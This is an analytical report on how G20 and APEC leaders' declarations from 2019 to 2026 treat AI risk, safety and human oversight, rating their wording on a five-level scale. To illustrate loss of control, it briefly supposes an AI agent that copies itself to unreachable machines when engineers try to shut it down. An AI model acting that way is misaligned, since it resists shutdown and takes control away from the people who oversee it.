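# How G20 and APEC leaders' declarations describe AI risk, safety and human oversight, 2019 to 2026

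## How the G20 and APEC write their declarations, and how to read them for AI risk

The Group of 20 (G20) and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) are forums in which governments discuss economic policy. The United States and China belong to both. Once a year the heads of government meet and adopt a leaders' declaration (or communiqué), a non-binding text that their officials negotiate beforehand. Since 2019 many of these declarations have included a passage on artificial intelligence (AI), mostly about growth, jobs and access to technology, with a smaller part about risks.

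G20 and APEC leaders' declarations are among the few texts on AI approved by both the United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The wording is therefore evidence of what the two governments can accept together. From 2019 to 2026, the leaders wrote almost nothing about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

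### Members and hosts

The G20 began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. Heads of government have taken part since 2008. The G20 website under South Africa's presidency lists 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union as members. The African Union joined in 2023, the only enlargement so far. The South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025), an assessment of the forum's first full round of presidencies, puts the members' share of world GDP at about 80%.

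The G20 has no charter, treaty or permanent secretariat. Each year one country holds the presidency, runs the meetings and hosts the summit. The 19 member countries form five groups of up to four, and the presidency passes to a different group each year. The United States is in a group with Australia, Canada and Saudi Arabia, and China is in one with Indonesia, Japan and South Korea. The previous, current and next hosts form a "troika" meant to provide continuity, but fewer than half of the members agreed in the review that it ensures follow-up on past commitments.

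A host's main power is over the agenda, and a subject that no working group handles is harder to get into the leaders' declaration. South Africa's G20 year had 21 working groups. When the United States took over on 1 December 2025, the State Department's *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (2025) named three themes, the first of which was prosperity through "limiting regulatory burdens". Two days later, in *America Welcomes a New G20* (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced four working groups for the year.

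APEC began in 1989 and has 21 members around the Pacific. Officials call them "economies" rather than countries, which lets Hong Kong and Chinese Taipei (Taiwan) take part alongside China. Nine members are also in the G20: Australia, Canada, China, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Russia, South Korea and the United States. India and the European Union belong to the G20 but not to APEC. Unlike the G20, APEC has a secretariat, which is in Singapore. APEC's *How we work* gives its central funding as 5 million US dollars a year.

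APEC's host also changes every year, and members settle the order well in advance. At Shenzhen in November 2026, the leaders named hosts for every year from 2027 to 2034 except 2029, starting with Vietnam, according to the Chinese version of their text in 中国网's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026). APEC keeps to economics and says it "does not deal with geopolitical issues".

### Who drafts, and how a phrase survives

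In the G20, the leaders' personal representatives, called sherpas, draft the declaration. The South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA) describes them as overseeing negotiations throughout the year. Below them, officials from the relevant ministries handle technical issues in working groups. A group's year often ends with a ministers' meeting, and what the ministers agree there goes to the sherpas as material for the leaders' declaration. Finance ministers and their deputies run a parallel track.

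APEC's senior officials do the work that sherpas do in the G20, and the months before the leaders met in Shenzhen show roughly how it proceeds. On 10 February 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, opened the year's first senior officials' meeting and asked for a "clear, substantive outcome document" (Xinhua, *Chinese FM outlines key tasks of APEC China 2026*, 2026). In July the ministers responsible for digital policy and AI issued a joint statement (APEC, 2026). The senior officials also met in Dalian, which Peru's representative called a crucial stage in preparing for the leaders' meeting (Shenzhen Government Online). On 17 November the senior officials' chair, the Chinese diplomat Chen Xu, announced that members had reached "an important consensus" on AI (AsiaOne, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, 2026). The leaders adopted their text two days later,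 so the officials had evidently done most of the bargaining over AI by then.

Both forums decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no member objects. A single sherpa can block a phrase, and the others can either drop the point or weaken it until the objection is withdrawn, for example by changing "must" to "should" or replacing a named danger with "challenges".

Negotiators also reuse wording from earlier texts, known as agreed language, because it needs no new bargaining. In the third paragraph of the Shenzhen text, in the English copy that the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone posted as *2026 APEC Leaders’ Shenzhen Outlook* (2026), the leaders commit themselves to APEC's "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building principles" and to making it an "incubator of ideas". Both phrases come from the Putrajaya Vision 2040, the long-term programme that APEC leaders adopted in 2020. Readers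 can infer from such repetition that nobody reopened the point, but they can infer much less about how strongly anyone still holds it. Changes are better evidence than repetition because negotiators usually have to argue over adding new words or dropping old ones.

The declarations do not legally bind governments. They are not treaties, and no court or penalty enforces them. In the 2025 review, 35% of the G20's members judged that the forum had not carried out its earlier commitments effectively. Some of them also argued that it had been able to reach consensus over the years because its commitments were non-binding, and warned against stricter monitoring.

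### What "agreed by both the United States and China" means

A text has the agreement of both governments if negotiators from both let it through and both governments took part in adopting it. Such agreement is much weaker than shared conviction, because each government accepts the declaration as a package and may tolerate a line on AI to get a line on trade. Consent also comes from the administration in office at the time. Of the ten joint texts in the table below, Joe Biden's administration approved six and Donald Trump's four.

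A declaration has the same standing whether or not a country's president attends in person. Both the 2023 New Delhi and 2025 Gyeongju declarations count as joint, although Premier Li Qiang took Xi Jinping's place at New Delhi and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took Trump's at the Gyeongju leaders' meeting.

| Text | Leaders met | Host | For the United States | For China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 Osaka | 28–29 June 2019 | Japan | Donald Trump | Xi Jinping |
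| G20 Riyadh (by video) | 21–22 November 2020 | Saudi Arabia | Donald Trump | Xi Jinping |
| G20 Rome | 30–31 October 2021 | Italy | Joe Biden | Xi Jinping (by video) |
| G20 Bali | 15–16 November 2022 | Indonesia | Joe Biden | Xi Jinping |
| G20 New Delhi | 9–10 September 2023 | India | Joe Biden | Li Qiang |
| APEC San Francisco | 15–17 November 2023 | United States | Joe Biden | Xi Jinping |
| APEC Lima | 15–16 November 2024 | Peru | Joe Biden | Xi Jinping |
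| G20 Rio de Janeiro | 18–19 November 2024 | Brazil | Joe Biden | Xi Jinping |
| APEC Gyeongju | 31 October–1 November 2025 | South Korea | Scott Bessent | Xi Jinping |
| **G20 Johannesburg** | 22–23 November 2025 | South Africa | **Absent: the United States did not join this text** | Li Qiang |
| APEC Shenzhen | 18–19 November 2026 | China | Donald Trump | Xi Jinping |
| G20 Miami | 14–15 December 2026 | United States | Still to come | Still to come |

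The Johannesburg declaration is the exception, because the summit adopted it without the United States, which the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto lists as "Absent (boycott)". The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concluded that a state does not gain a veto by staying away. Consensus in the G20 can therefore mean consensus among the members that attend. The declaration is evidence of what China would accept on AI, but not of what the United States would accept.

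A year later, Trump and Xi both spoke in Shenzhen, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). The Miami dates come from the G20 Research Group's *2026 Miami Summit* (2025).

### Five levels of wording

A scale from 0 to 4 makes the texts comparable. In the table below, one invented sentence climbs through all five wording levels.

| Wording level | What the leaders name | The invented sentence |
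|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI only as an opportunity | "We will use AI to raise productivity." |
| 1 | Unspecified "risks" | "We will use AI to raise productivity while addressing its risks." |
| 2 | Particular harms, or misuse by people | "We will use AI to raise productivity while combating its use in fraud." |
| 3 | Safety or human oversight of the systems themselves | "We will use AI to raise productivity while keeping AI systems safe and under human oversight." |
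| 4 | Loss of control, or risks specific to frontier AI | "We will use AI to raise productivity while preventing advanced AI systems from escaping human control." |

Each declaration gets the level of its most far-reaching phrase. Words like "human-centric" and "responsible" are not enough for level 3, because they don't refer to the safety of a system or to anyone's power to intervene. Level 4 covers all control-risk wording, meaning text that names loss of control, or AI acting against human intent, as a risk. It also covers any sentence that singles out the most capable models as a source of danger, even if the word "control" is missing.

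The most important distinction here is between misuse (level 2) and loss of control (level 4). Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with AI, as when a swindler clones a young woman's voice and phones her father to ask for money. The software does what its user wants, and the police have a person to look for. Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, a company might let an AI agent run its servers, and when engineers try to shut the agent down, it copies itself to machines they cannot reach. A law against fraud would not help those engineers. They needed tests before release, monitoring while the agent ran, and a working way to stop it.

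So even a stern declaration about misuse does not address loss of control. The two can overlap, for example if a criminal released a system that nobody could then stop. Many harms are neither. A hiring program might turn down older applicants without anyone having intended it, and the engineers can correct the program once they notice. Such harms count as level 2 if the leaders name them.

Human oversight is the ability of people to supervise an AI system and intervene in what it does. It ranks one step below loss of control because leaders can call for oversight without saying what would happen if it failed. They can also call for it without saying how strong it must be, so the phrase would cover both an official who reads a weekly report and an engineer ready to shut the system down at any moment.

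### Where the scale misleads

The level records what the leaders named, not what they promised to do. At Shenzhen, for instance, the leaders "encourage economies to address potential risks", but an economy that does nothing about those risks breaks no promise. A level 4 phrase after a verb like "note" could easily require less of governments than a level 2 phrase after "commit". The level also doesn't measure emphasis, because one clause in a long declaration scores as high as a whole section would. The levels are only ranks, so the step from 3 to 4 may be far harder to negotiate than the step from 0 to 1.

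It also matters which document the wording appears in, because leaders often adopt or welcome other documents alongside the declaration, and readers can easily confuse them. In *Shenzhen APEC*, the columnist Gurjit Singh (2026) counts three accompanying documents at Shenzhen. The leaders also adopted a separate statement on technology and jobs, which Xinhua published as *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026). Singh adds that China listed 50 outcomes from its year as chair, but a host's own list is not a negotiated text. Annexes and ministers' statements carry less weight than the leaders' declaration, since heads of government have put less of their own authority behind each line. Strong wording in an annex is worth reporting, but it does not raise the declaration's level.

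Translations also differ, sometimes on whether they mention AI. In paragraph 12 of the English copy from the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, the leaders warn of "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies", with no mention of AI. The Chinese version on 中国网, a state news portal, includes 人工智能 (artificial intelligence) in that passage. The Russian wording quoted in *Лидеры АТЭС призвали бороться с мошенничеством и злоупотреблениями ИИ*, on the state news site Vesti.ru, also mentions AI. It is unclear why the versions differ. English is APEC's working language, so the level is based on the English wording, but the other versions suggest what some members thought they had agreed to. The Chinese hosts also use a different title, the "Shenzhen Outlook", for the document that APEC (2026) files as the "2026 APEC Leaders' Declaration".

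## Osaka 2019: the G20 AI Principles and their repetition until 2022

The G20 AI Principles, which the leaders welcomed at Osaka in June 2019, closely follow a text that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had adopted about five weeks earlier. The OECD is a group of mostly rich countries that writes common standards for economic policy. Unlike the United States, China is not a member, so it welcomed the principles through the G20.

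### From Paris to Tsukuba

The OECD's digital policy committee agreed in May 2018 to form an expert group on AI. More than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and the committee turned their work into a draft. Ministers adopted the draft on 22 May 2019 as the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first AI standard agreed between governments. OECD recommendations have no legal force, but the OECD expects governments that adhere to them to "do their best to implement" them.

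Forty-two countries backed the text that May, including all 36 countries then in the OECD. The technology news site VentureBeat listed the other six as Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. So 13 of the G20's 19 countries had already backed the text when the G20 took up the subject. The remaining six were China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

American officials helped write the principles. In White House remarks in Paris that week, Michael Kratsios, then President Trump's deputy assistant for technology policy, said that the United States had worked with its partners to "draft the principles you will see tomorrow". He also said that research on difficult questions should come before any proposal to regulate, and VentureBeat reported that he warned against rules that stifle innovation. Fiona Alexander of the US Commerce Department stressed trust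 and democratic values. In *U.S. Joins with OECD in Adopting Global AI Principles* (2019), she called the agreement the "first significant step in a global approach" to trustworthy AI. The National Observer (2019) quoted Andrew Wyckoff, an OECD official, as saying that Washington wanted the text to offer a path "more in line with the OECD and our values".

The G20's trade and digital ministers then met together for the first time, on 8 and 9 June in Tsukuba, north-east of Tokyo. The Japan Times (2019) expected consensus to be difficult, above all on trade, where American and Chinese interests clashed. The ministers of the G20 (2019) did record a disagreement in the trade half of their statement. They wrote that "many members" wanted stronger rules on industrial subsidies, wording that negotiators use when some members would not accept a point. The AI section records no such disagreement.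 The ministers traced the G20's digital work back to the Chinese presidency of 2016, so China also had some stake in it.

The G20 (2019) attached the principles to the ministers' statement as an annex, eighteen days after the OECD adopted them. China thus accepted a text under which the people who build and run AI should respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". This may have been a small concession for Beijing, because the annex does not define "democratic values" and the Chinese government calls its own system democratic.

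China and the other newcomers also took on less than the OECD's adherents had. The adherents recommended to each other that they "promote and implement" the principles, and they gave an OECD committee the job of reporting on implementation after five years. The G20 annex contains no such review. In its opening line, the G20 "supports" the first half, the principles for companies and others who work with AI, but uses the weaker "takes note of" for the second half, the recommendations to governments. One of those recommendations may have been awkward for some G20 members, since it has governments working together "in the OECD", and eight G20 countries did not belong to it.

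### What the leaders kept at Osaka

Three weeks later, the leaders took most of their AI passage from the Tsukuba statement but left out the parts about risk. The ministers had written that responsible AI could help to achieve a sustainable and inclusive society, "mitigating risks to wider societal values". Paragraph 12 of the Osaka declaration (G20, 2019) repeats that sentence almost word for word but omits the quoted phrase. It also omits the ministers' list of challenges that AI may present, which included changes in the labour market, privacy, security and ethical issues. The leaders "welcome" the principles, rather than being "guided by" them as the ministers were.

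The ministers' statement is at level 2 on the wording scale because it names particular harms. The leaders' declaration is at level 0 because it names no risk from AI. The leaders committed themselves to a "human-centered approach to AI" to "foster public trust", which could imply that the public has reason for distrust. Their next sentence concerns "security gaps and vulnerabilities" in the digital economy as a whole. The declaration mentions AI again in paragraph 25, as a tool for farming.

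The leaders' negotiators had to reduce four paragraphs on AI to two sentences, and whoever made the cuts may have thought that the annex covered the rest, so the absence of the word "risks" does not show that anyone objected to it. The choice of verb looks more deliberate. In the same declaration, the leaders "endorse" two other sets of principles, on infrastructure investment and on protecting whistleblowers, but only "welcome" the AI principles. They also call the AI principles "non-binding", although nothing in a G20 declaration binds anyone. Somebody evidently wanted that reassurance in writing, though it is not known who.

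Readers could easily miss the difference. In its assessment of the summit, the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) described the principles as "endorsed". It also observed that the leaders had not gone into the specifics. Those are in the annex, one of 19 listed in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Outcome Documents*.

### What the principles ask, and of whom

Most of the duties in the first half of the annex fall on "AI actors", a term the G20 copied from the OECD without its definition. The OECD defines them as the organisations and individuals who play an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, including those who deploy or operate it. Three of the five principles relate to risk.

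The principle on human-centred values (1.2) is the only one that touches on human oversight. Under it, AI actors should put in place safeguards, "such as capacity for human determination", so that AI systems respect rights and freedoms. For example, if a benefits office's software flags a family for fraud, a caseworker should be able to open the file and decide otherwise. This is a form of human oversight, so the phrase reaches level 3, but only barely. Human determination is given as an example rather than a requirement, the safeguards need only be "appropriate to the context", and the principle is concerned with decisions about people. It does not address whether engineers must be able to shut down a running system.

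Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety, is a clearer case of level 3. AI systems should be safe throughout their lives, "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions", and should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". The annex does not specify who judges what is unreasonable. That sentence gives the duty to nobody in particular, but two further clauses give duties to AI actors. They should keep records of the data, processes and decisions behind a system, so that others can analyse what it did, and they should manage risk at every phase of the system's life, including risks to "privacy, digital security, safety and bias". How much each actor should do depends on its role and its "ability to act". A developer who followed all this would have tested the system and kept good records, but the principle does not cover what should happen if the system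 behaved badly anyway.

Under the single-sentence accountability principle (1.5), AI actors should be accountable for "the proper functioning of AI systems" and for respecting the other principles. It does not specify to whom they are accountable or what happens if they fail. On its own it would score 0 because it mentions no risk, and any force it has comes from the other principles.

None of the three gives governments a task. The annex comes closest to government testing in its second half, where governments should consider "a controlled environment in which AI systems can be tested, and scaled-up", but the purpose is to help systems move from research to the market faster.

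The annex as a whole therefore reaches level 3, three levels above the declaration that welcomed it. This was a meaningful result for 2019 because both governments allowed a text on the safety of AI systems throughout their life cycle, even if only in an annex.

### What the OECD added in 2024

The OECD revised its Recommendation on 3 May 2024, mainly because of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. Its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said in the OECD announcement that the new version addressed "general-purpose and generative AI". The changes that matter for risk are these:

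| Subject | G20 AI Principles (2019) | OECD Recommendation (revised 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| People's role | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight" |
| What the safeguards are for | Respect for rights and values | Also misuse, intentional or not, and use outside a system's intended purpose |
| A system that misbehaves | No wording | People can override, repair or decommission it safely |
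| False information | No wording | AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies |
| Risk management | Part of the safety principle | Part of accountability, with labour and intellectual property rights among the risks |

The third row fills the gap in principle 1.4. Mechanisms should be in place so that people can step in where AI systems "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". To follow this, an engineer would have to build the means of stopping the system before releasing it, and she could check that they worked.

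The sentence is closer to control-risk wording than anything in the 2019 text, but it belongs at level 3. "Undesired behaviour" covers a chatbot that insults customers as well as an agent that copies itself to another company's servers, so the phrase is not specific to AI acting against human intent. The OECD also assumed that the override will work, whereas a level 4 text would say that it might not. The duty is weak, since the mechanisms should exist only "as appropriate".

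The OECD's revision did not change the G20's principles, because the G20 had copied the 2019 wording into its own annex. To adopt the OECD's sentence on overriding AI systems, the G20's members would have to agree on it separately, and China, which had no say in the revision, could object. There is no sign that the leaders have adopted it. Every declaration up to New Delhi in 2023 came before the revision. The New Delhi declaration and the 2024 Rio de Janeiro declaration both mention human oversight, but neither adds that people must be able to override a system. A ministers' statement may have used the OECD's phrase since, but that would not alter the principles.

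The OECD and G20 principles began as one text, but there are now two versions. The OECD principles that American officials invoke today include an override clause that is missing from the principles G20 leaders reaffirm.

### Riyadh and Rome: repetition with small changes

The G20 leaders first repeated the principles in 2020, at a summit held by video during the pandemic. Their digital ministers had already reaffirmed the principles that July and added examples of national policies. Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Ministers reiterate commitment to promoting human-centred AI* lists the areas these examples cover as research and development, a digital ecosystem, an enabling policy environment, and skills. These areas match the headings of the annex's second half, so the recommendations that the G20 had only taken note of in 2019 shaped what governments reported a year later. This is unsurprising,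 since a ministry can describe its research budget more easily than it can show that AI systems in its country are safe. The ministers' declaration, in the copy that Eye of Riyadh published, also mentions "trustworthiness" among the policy examples, as well as a dialogue that the Saudi presidency had held on trustworthy AI in the pandemic response.

Paragraph 19 of the G20's *Leaders' Declaration* (2020) reduced all this to one sentence. The leaders had committed themselves to a human-centred approach at Osaka, but at Riyadh they promised only to "promote multi-stakeholder discussions" to advance innovation and such an approach. They no longer welcomed the principles themselves, which are named only in the title of the policy examples. The sentence mentions no risk from AI, and the level is again 0.

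The same declaration was stricter about another new technology. Two paragraphs earlier, the leaders wrote that "global stablecoins", private digital currencies whose issuers promise a steady value, should not "commence operation" until they met all the relevant legal, regulatory and oversight requirements. They repeated the point at Rome a year later. Both governments therefore twice approved the principle that a product should stay off the market until regulators are satisfied. The leaders had a report on stablecoins from the Financial Stability Board, a body of financial regulators that works for the G20, but they had no such help with AI. Finance ministries were also defending powers over money that they already had.

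At the Riyadh summit, Xi Jinping said that China "supports strengthening dialogues on artificial intelligence" and proposed a conference on it "at an appropriate time", according to a summary of his speech in the Thai newspaper The Nation, *Xi: Make COVID vaccines public good*. Like the declaration, this proposal offers more discussion, and the summary does not link it to any particular danger. By contrast, Xi's offer on data security was based on a named text, China's own Global Initiative on Data Security.

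In 2021 the leaders' text again named the principles. In paragraph 47 of the Rome declaration, the G20 leaders said they would "advance the implementation" of the principles, which is stronger wording than "welcome" or "promote discussions". They also described AI as "trustworthy" as well as human-centred. But they treated implementation as an economic matter. The rest of the paragraph covers competition, innovation, diversity and international cooperation on research, with attention to small firms and start-ups, and ends with a collection of policies for getting such firms to adopt AI.

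The ministers had again been more specific than the leaders. At Trieste that August, the digital ministers of the G20 (2021) wanted AI that is, among other things, "robust, accountable, responsible, safe and secure". They also warned that technologies such as AI expose children to more complex privacy risks. The ministers mainly discussed the low uptake of AI among small firms, so they treated safety as a condition on adoption rather than a separate topic. Still, their list reaches level 3, and the leaders reduced it to "trustworthy".

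Rome gets a 0 here because the one paragraph of its declaration that mentions AI describes only benefits. In paragraph 53, the leaders want scientific research, "including on digital technology", to proceed safely and securely, "taking into account the risks stemming from cutting-edge technologies". Anyone who counts AI among those technologies can read this as level 1, but the paragraph does not mention AI.

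### Bali: no AI at all

The G20's *G–20 Bali Leaders' Declaration* (2022) does not contain the words "artificial intelligence" or refer to the G20 AI Principles. The nearest passage is in paragraph 39, where the leaders wrote that automation and digital technologies "are reshaping the world of work". In paragraph 24 they listed problems of the digital economy, such as disinformation, cyber threats and online abuse, without connecting them to AI. The declaration still uses the term "human-centric", but now to describe digital transformation in general. It cannot be rated on the scale, because even level 0 requires that the leaders mention AI.

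Russia's invasion of Ukraine may explain this only in part. The digital ministers met in Bali on 1 September and failed to agree on a declaration, because some members wanted to condemn the war and others held that it was outside the group's mandate. However, the G20's *Minister's Letter and Chair's Summary* (2022), from the Indonesian chair, Johnny G. Plate, records consensus on everything else. The leaders later adopted a 52-paragraph declaration that covered topics such as tourism and the creative economy.

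The agenda better explains the omission. Indonesia had chosen three priorities for its digital working group: connectivity after the pandemic, digital skills, and the flow of data across borders. The chair's summary lists AI, along with cloud computing and blockchain-type ledgers, among the technologies for which employers need trained workers. The ministers produced no AI item, so the sherpas had nothing new on AI to put before the leaders. They could easily have reused the sentence from Rome, but nobody seems to have thought it worth the space. The leaders adopted the declaration on 16 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

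## New Delhi 2023 and Rio de Janeiro 2024: human oversight enters the G20 leaders' text

G20 leaders adopted the New Delhi declaration (G20, 2023) on 9 September 2023, ten months after Bali. Paragraph 61 is devoted to AI and lists safety and "appropriate human oversight" among the matters that governments have to deal with, which puts the declaration at level 3 on the wording scale. Earlier leaders' declarations scored 0, except Bali's, which left AI out. The Rio de Janeiro declaration of November 2024 repeats most of the paragraph and is also at level 3.

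### The New Delhi paragraph

The leaders first said that AI "promises prosperity and expansion of the global digital economy". They then said they would use it for the public good "while protecting people's rights and safety", and listed eleven matters that "must be addressed" to make AI responsible. Six concern rights and fair treatment (human rights, fairness, ethics, biases, privacy and data protection), and the other five are transparency, accountability, regulation, safety and human oversight. "Biases" is the only item that is itself a harm, and the leaders gave no example of what could go wrong with any of the others.

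The leaders then reaffirmed the G20 AI Principles of 2019 and promised to "endeavour to share information" on ways of using AI. They also promised to promote responsible AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for 2030, and to take a "pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" that "maximizes the benefits" of AI and "takes into account the risks associated with the use of AI".

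The wording "regulatory/governance" probably made agreement easier, because it covered both the binding AI law that the European Union was then negotiating and the voluntary codes that other governments preferred. The commitment on risks is weaker than the one on benefits, since governments are to maximise the benefits but only take the risks into account. The risks are also those of *using* AI, which fits careless use by an employer or fraud better than a model that misbehaves in the laboratory before anyone has used it.

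At Osaka and Rome, the leaders shortened what their digital ministers had written about AI, but before the New Delhi summit the ministers wrote almost nothing about it. India's communications minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, named three priorities for the digital ministers' meeting in Bengaluru in August 2023: digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments), cybersecurity and skills, according to Asian Lite's *G20 ministers agree to adopt digital public infrastructure* (2023). In the main text of the G20's *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023), the ministers mentioned AI only as one of the topics Brazil planned to take up the following year. An annex on training adds that some workers may lose their jobs to automation and AI. The leaders' paragraph on AI therefore came from somewhere else, most likely the sherpas.

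### What "appropriate human oversight" commits a government to

The phrase "must be addressed" commits governments to very little, because it does not specify who must act or how. The list mixes aims (fairness), problems (biases) and tools (regulation), so the negotiators needed a verb broad enough to cover all three. A government could address regulation by passing a law, repealing one or commissioning a study, and it could address human oversight just by holding a conference on it.

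The word "appropriate" is sensible because some systems need more oversight than others. A streaming service doesn't need a person to approve every film it recommends, but a doctor should check the dose that a hospital's program proposes. However, the leaders set no threshold above which oversight becomes necessary, and named no kind of system that always needs it, whether medical software, weapons or frontier AI. Each government can decide what is appropriate, and might decide that some systems need no oversight.

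The phrase also doesn't specify what the overseer must be able to do. Suppose a bank lets an AI agent move money between accounts overnight, and a manager reads the log each morning. She is overseeing the agent, but any bad transfer she notices will have gone through hours earlier. To rule this out, the leaders would have had to add that people must be able to interrupt a system while it is running. The OECD added something close to that to its own principles eight months later.

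Even a strict duty to be able to stop AI systems would stay at level 3, because it would not mention loss of control as a risk. Governments can want human oversight for other reasons, such as giving a rejected applicant someone to appeal to. The negotiators probably had something closer to this in mind, since most of the other items on the list are about rights.

The leaders included no responsible body or date in the AI paragraph, though they made firmer commitments elsewhere in the same declaration. In paragraph 58, they endorsed the Financial Stability Board's recommendations for the "regulation, supervision and oversight" of crypto-assets, asked the Board to promote them worldwide, and had finance ministers take up a roadmap that October. In paragraph 65, they committed to halving the digital gender gap by 2030.

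The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto later checked whether members had kept their promises. For AI, its *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) assessed a different sentence, in which the leaders promised to promote cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI". Every member got full marks, including the United States and China. The list would have been harder to score, since it is hard to think of a government action that would clearly break it.

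The phrase is still an advance on Osaka in one respect. Human oversight is now a separate item in the text the leaders themselves adopted, whereas at Osaka it was only an example in an annex. But the Osaka annex made those who build and run AI responsible for oversight, and the New Delhi list does not assign that responsibility to anyone.

### How the paragraph was negotiated, and what leaders said afterwards

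AI seems to have given the negotiators little trouble. On 8 September, the day before the summit, Reuters saw a draft in which the sherpas had agreed 75 paragraphs and left only the one on the "geopolitical situation" blank (Cyprus Mail, *G20 draft declaration leaves paragraph on Ukraine blank*, 2023). The main disputes that Laskar (2023) listed that week in *Stage set for 2 days of tough parleys* were over Ukraine, fossil fuels and debt. In an account on the news site ThePrint, India's sherpa, Amitabh Kant, recalled that climate and energy had also been contentious and that the deadlock over Ukraine was still unresolved after more than 16 drafts, but he did not mention AI.

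Indian officials also stressed the members' unity. According to LatestLY's *India Worked Very Closely with Brazil, S Africa, Indonesia for Consensus* (2023), Kant told reporters that all 83 paragraphs had "100 per cent consensus". The magazine India Writes quoted the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, as saying that China was "very supportive of all the outcomes". Hosts tend to say such things, but the draft that Reuters saw supports these statements on AI.

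So either nobody asked for stronger wording on AI, or somebody asked early and gave up. The published accounts don't show which, and although drafts might, few are public. The copy of the G20 declaration on the Indian foreign ministry's website has "Zero Draft", the usual name for a host's first version, at the top of its pages. This seems to be a leftover header, because the AI paragraph is identical to the final one.

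The leaders discussed AI on 10 September, a day after adopting the declaration, so their remarks show what some of them wanted but could not have changed the text. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, proposed a framework for "responsible human-centric" AI governance and wanted all nations to share in the benefits of AI, according to the Lokmat Times' *Framework needed for responsible AI governance, global standards for crypto currency regulation* (2023). Germany's finance minister, Christian Lindner, spoke of common rules on AI ethics and said that work on them was only starting, according to Bloomberg News' *G-20 Broadens Debate on AI Risks and Mulls Global Oversight* (2023).

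Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, went furthest. In *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (2023), she said the world needed a "new global framework for AI risks" to protect it against "systemic societal risks". She also wanted a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists would report on what AI might do. "Systemic" risks could include loss of control, but she didn't mention it. Three days later, in her annual address to the European Parliament, she quoted a warning by AI researchers and executives about "the risk of extinction from AI", which her published remarks to the G20 leave out.

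Modi did refer to frontier AI in December 2023, when he addressed the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that work together on AI policy. He recalled India's G20 proposal and asked for a global framework with protocols for testing and deploying "high-risk or frontier AI tools", according to PMIndia's *PM's address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023* (2023). By then the United States, China and India had all joined the Bletchley Declaration, which is about frontier AI, and Modi may have taken the term from there. India therefore had no lasting objection to the word "frontier", although it is unclear whether anyone suggested it in September. Two years later, at the Johannesburg summit, Modi called for a global compact under which people would make the ultimate decisions, according to The Free Press Journal's *At G20, PM Modi Calls For Human-Centric AI*.

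### What Rio kept, changed and added

In Rio de Janeiro, the leaders of the G20 (2024) gave AI three paragraphs under its own heading. The first, paragraph 77, revises the New Delhi text. The table follows the order of the Rio version, and its last row comes from paragraph 78.

| Subject | New Delhi 2023 | Rio de Janeiro 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | AI "promises prosperity" | Unchanged |
| Aim | Use AI "for the public good" | Use AI "for good and for all" |
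| What the list should ensure | "Responsible" AI | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI |
| The list | Eleven matters, including safety and "appropriate human oversight" | The same eleven, plus "data governance" |
| Kinds of AI | None named | Opportunities of AI, "including Generative AI", while "mindful of its challenges" |
| Approach to rules | "Will pursue" one that "takes into account the risks" | "Will seek to promote" one that "will limit risks" |
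| International governance | "Further discussions" | Unchanged, but with "the voices of developed and developing countries" |
| United Nations | Not mentioned in the AI paragraph | Has a role "alongside other existing fora" |
| Unequal access | Share the benefits equitably | Also "growing digital divides" and help for developing countries |
| Earlier texts reaffirmed | G20 AI Principles | G20 AI Principles and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI |
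| Sharing information on uses of AI | "Endeavour to share" | Dropped |
| Uses to promote | The Sustainable Development Goals | Education, health and women's empowerment |

The Rio de Janeiro declaration keeps "appropriate human oversight" in the same position in the list as the New Delhi declaration, with the same verb, so the negotiators either left the phrase alone or could not agree on a better one. They added only "data governance" to the list, although AI had developed quickly that year.

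In Rio de Janeiro, the leaders both strengthened and weakened the sentence on rules. They referred to limiting risks, whereas in New Delhi they had referred only to taking them into account, which a government can do and still accept the risks. They also dropped the words that tied the risks to the *use* of AI. But they said they would only "seek to promote" this approach, when in New Delhi they had said they would pursue it.

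Before the G20 leaders used the phrase "safe, secure, and trustworthy", it had appeared in the title of a United Nations General Assembly resolution, which the United States proposed and the Assembly adopted by consensus in March 2024. The G20's digital ministers cited that resolution in September, along with a second one, proposed by China, on helping countries build their AI capacity. Both appear to have influenced the Rio text, which uses the adjectives from the American resolution and calls for "capacity building for developing countries". The adjectives shift the emphasis from people's conduct to the qualities of AI itself, but the text doesn't say how to test for those qualities.

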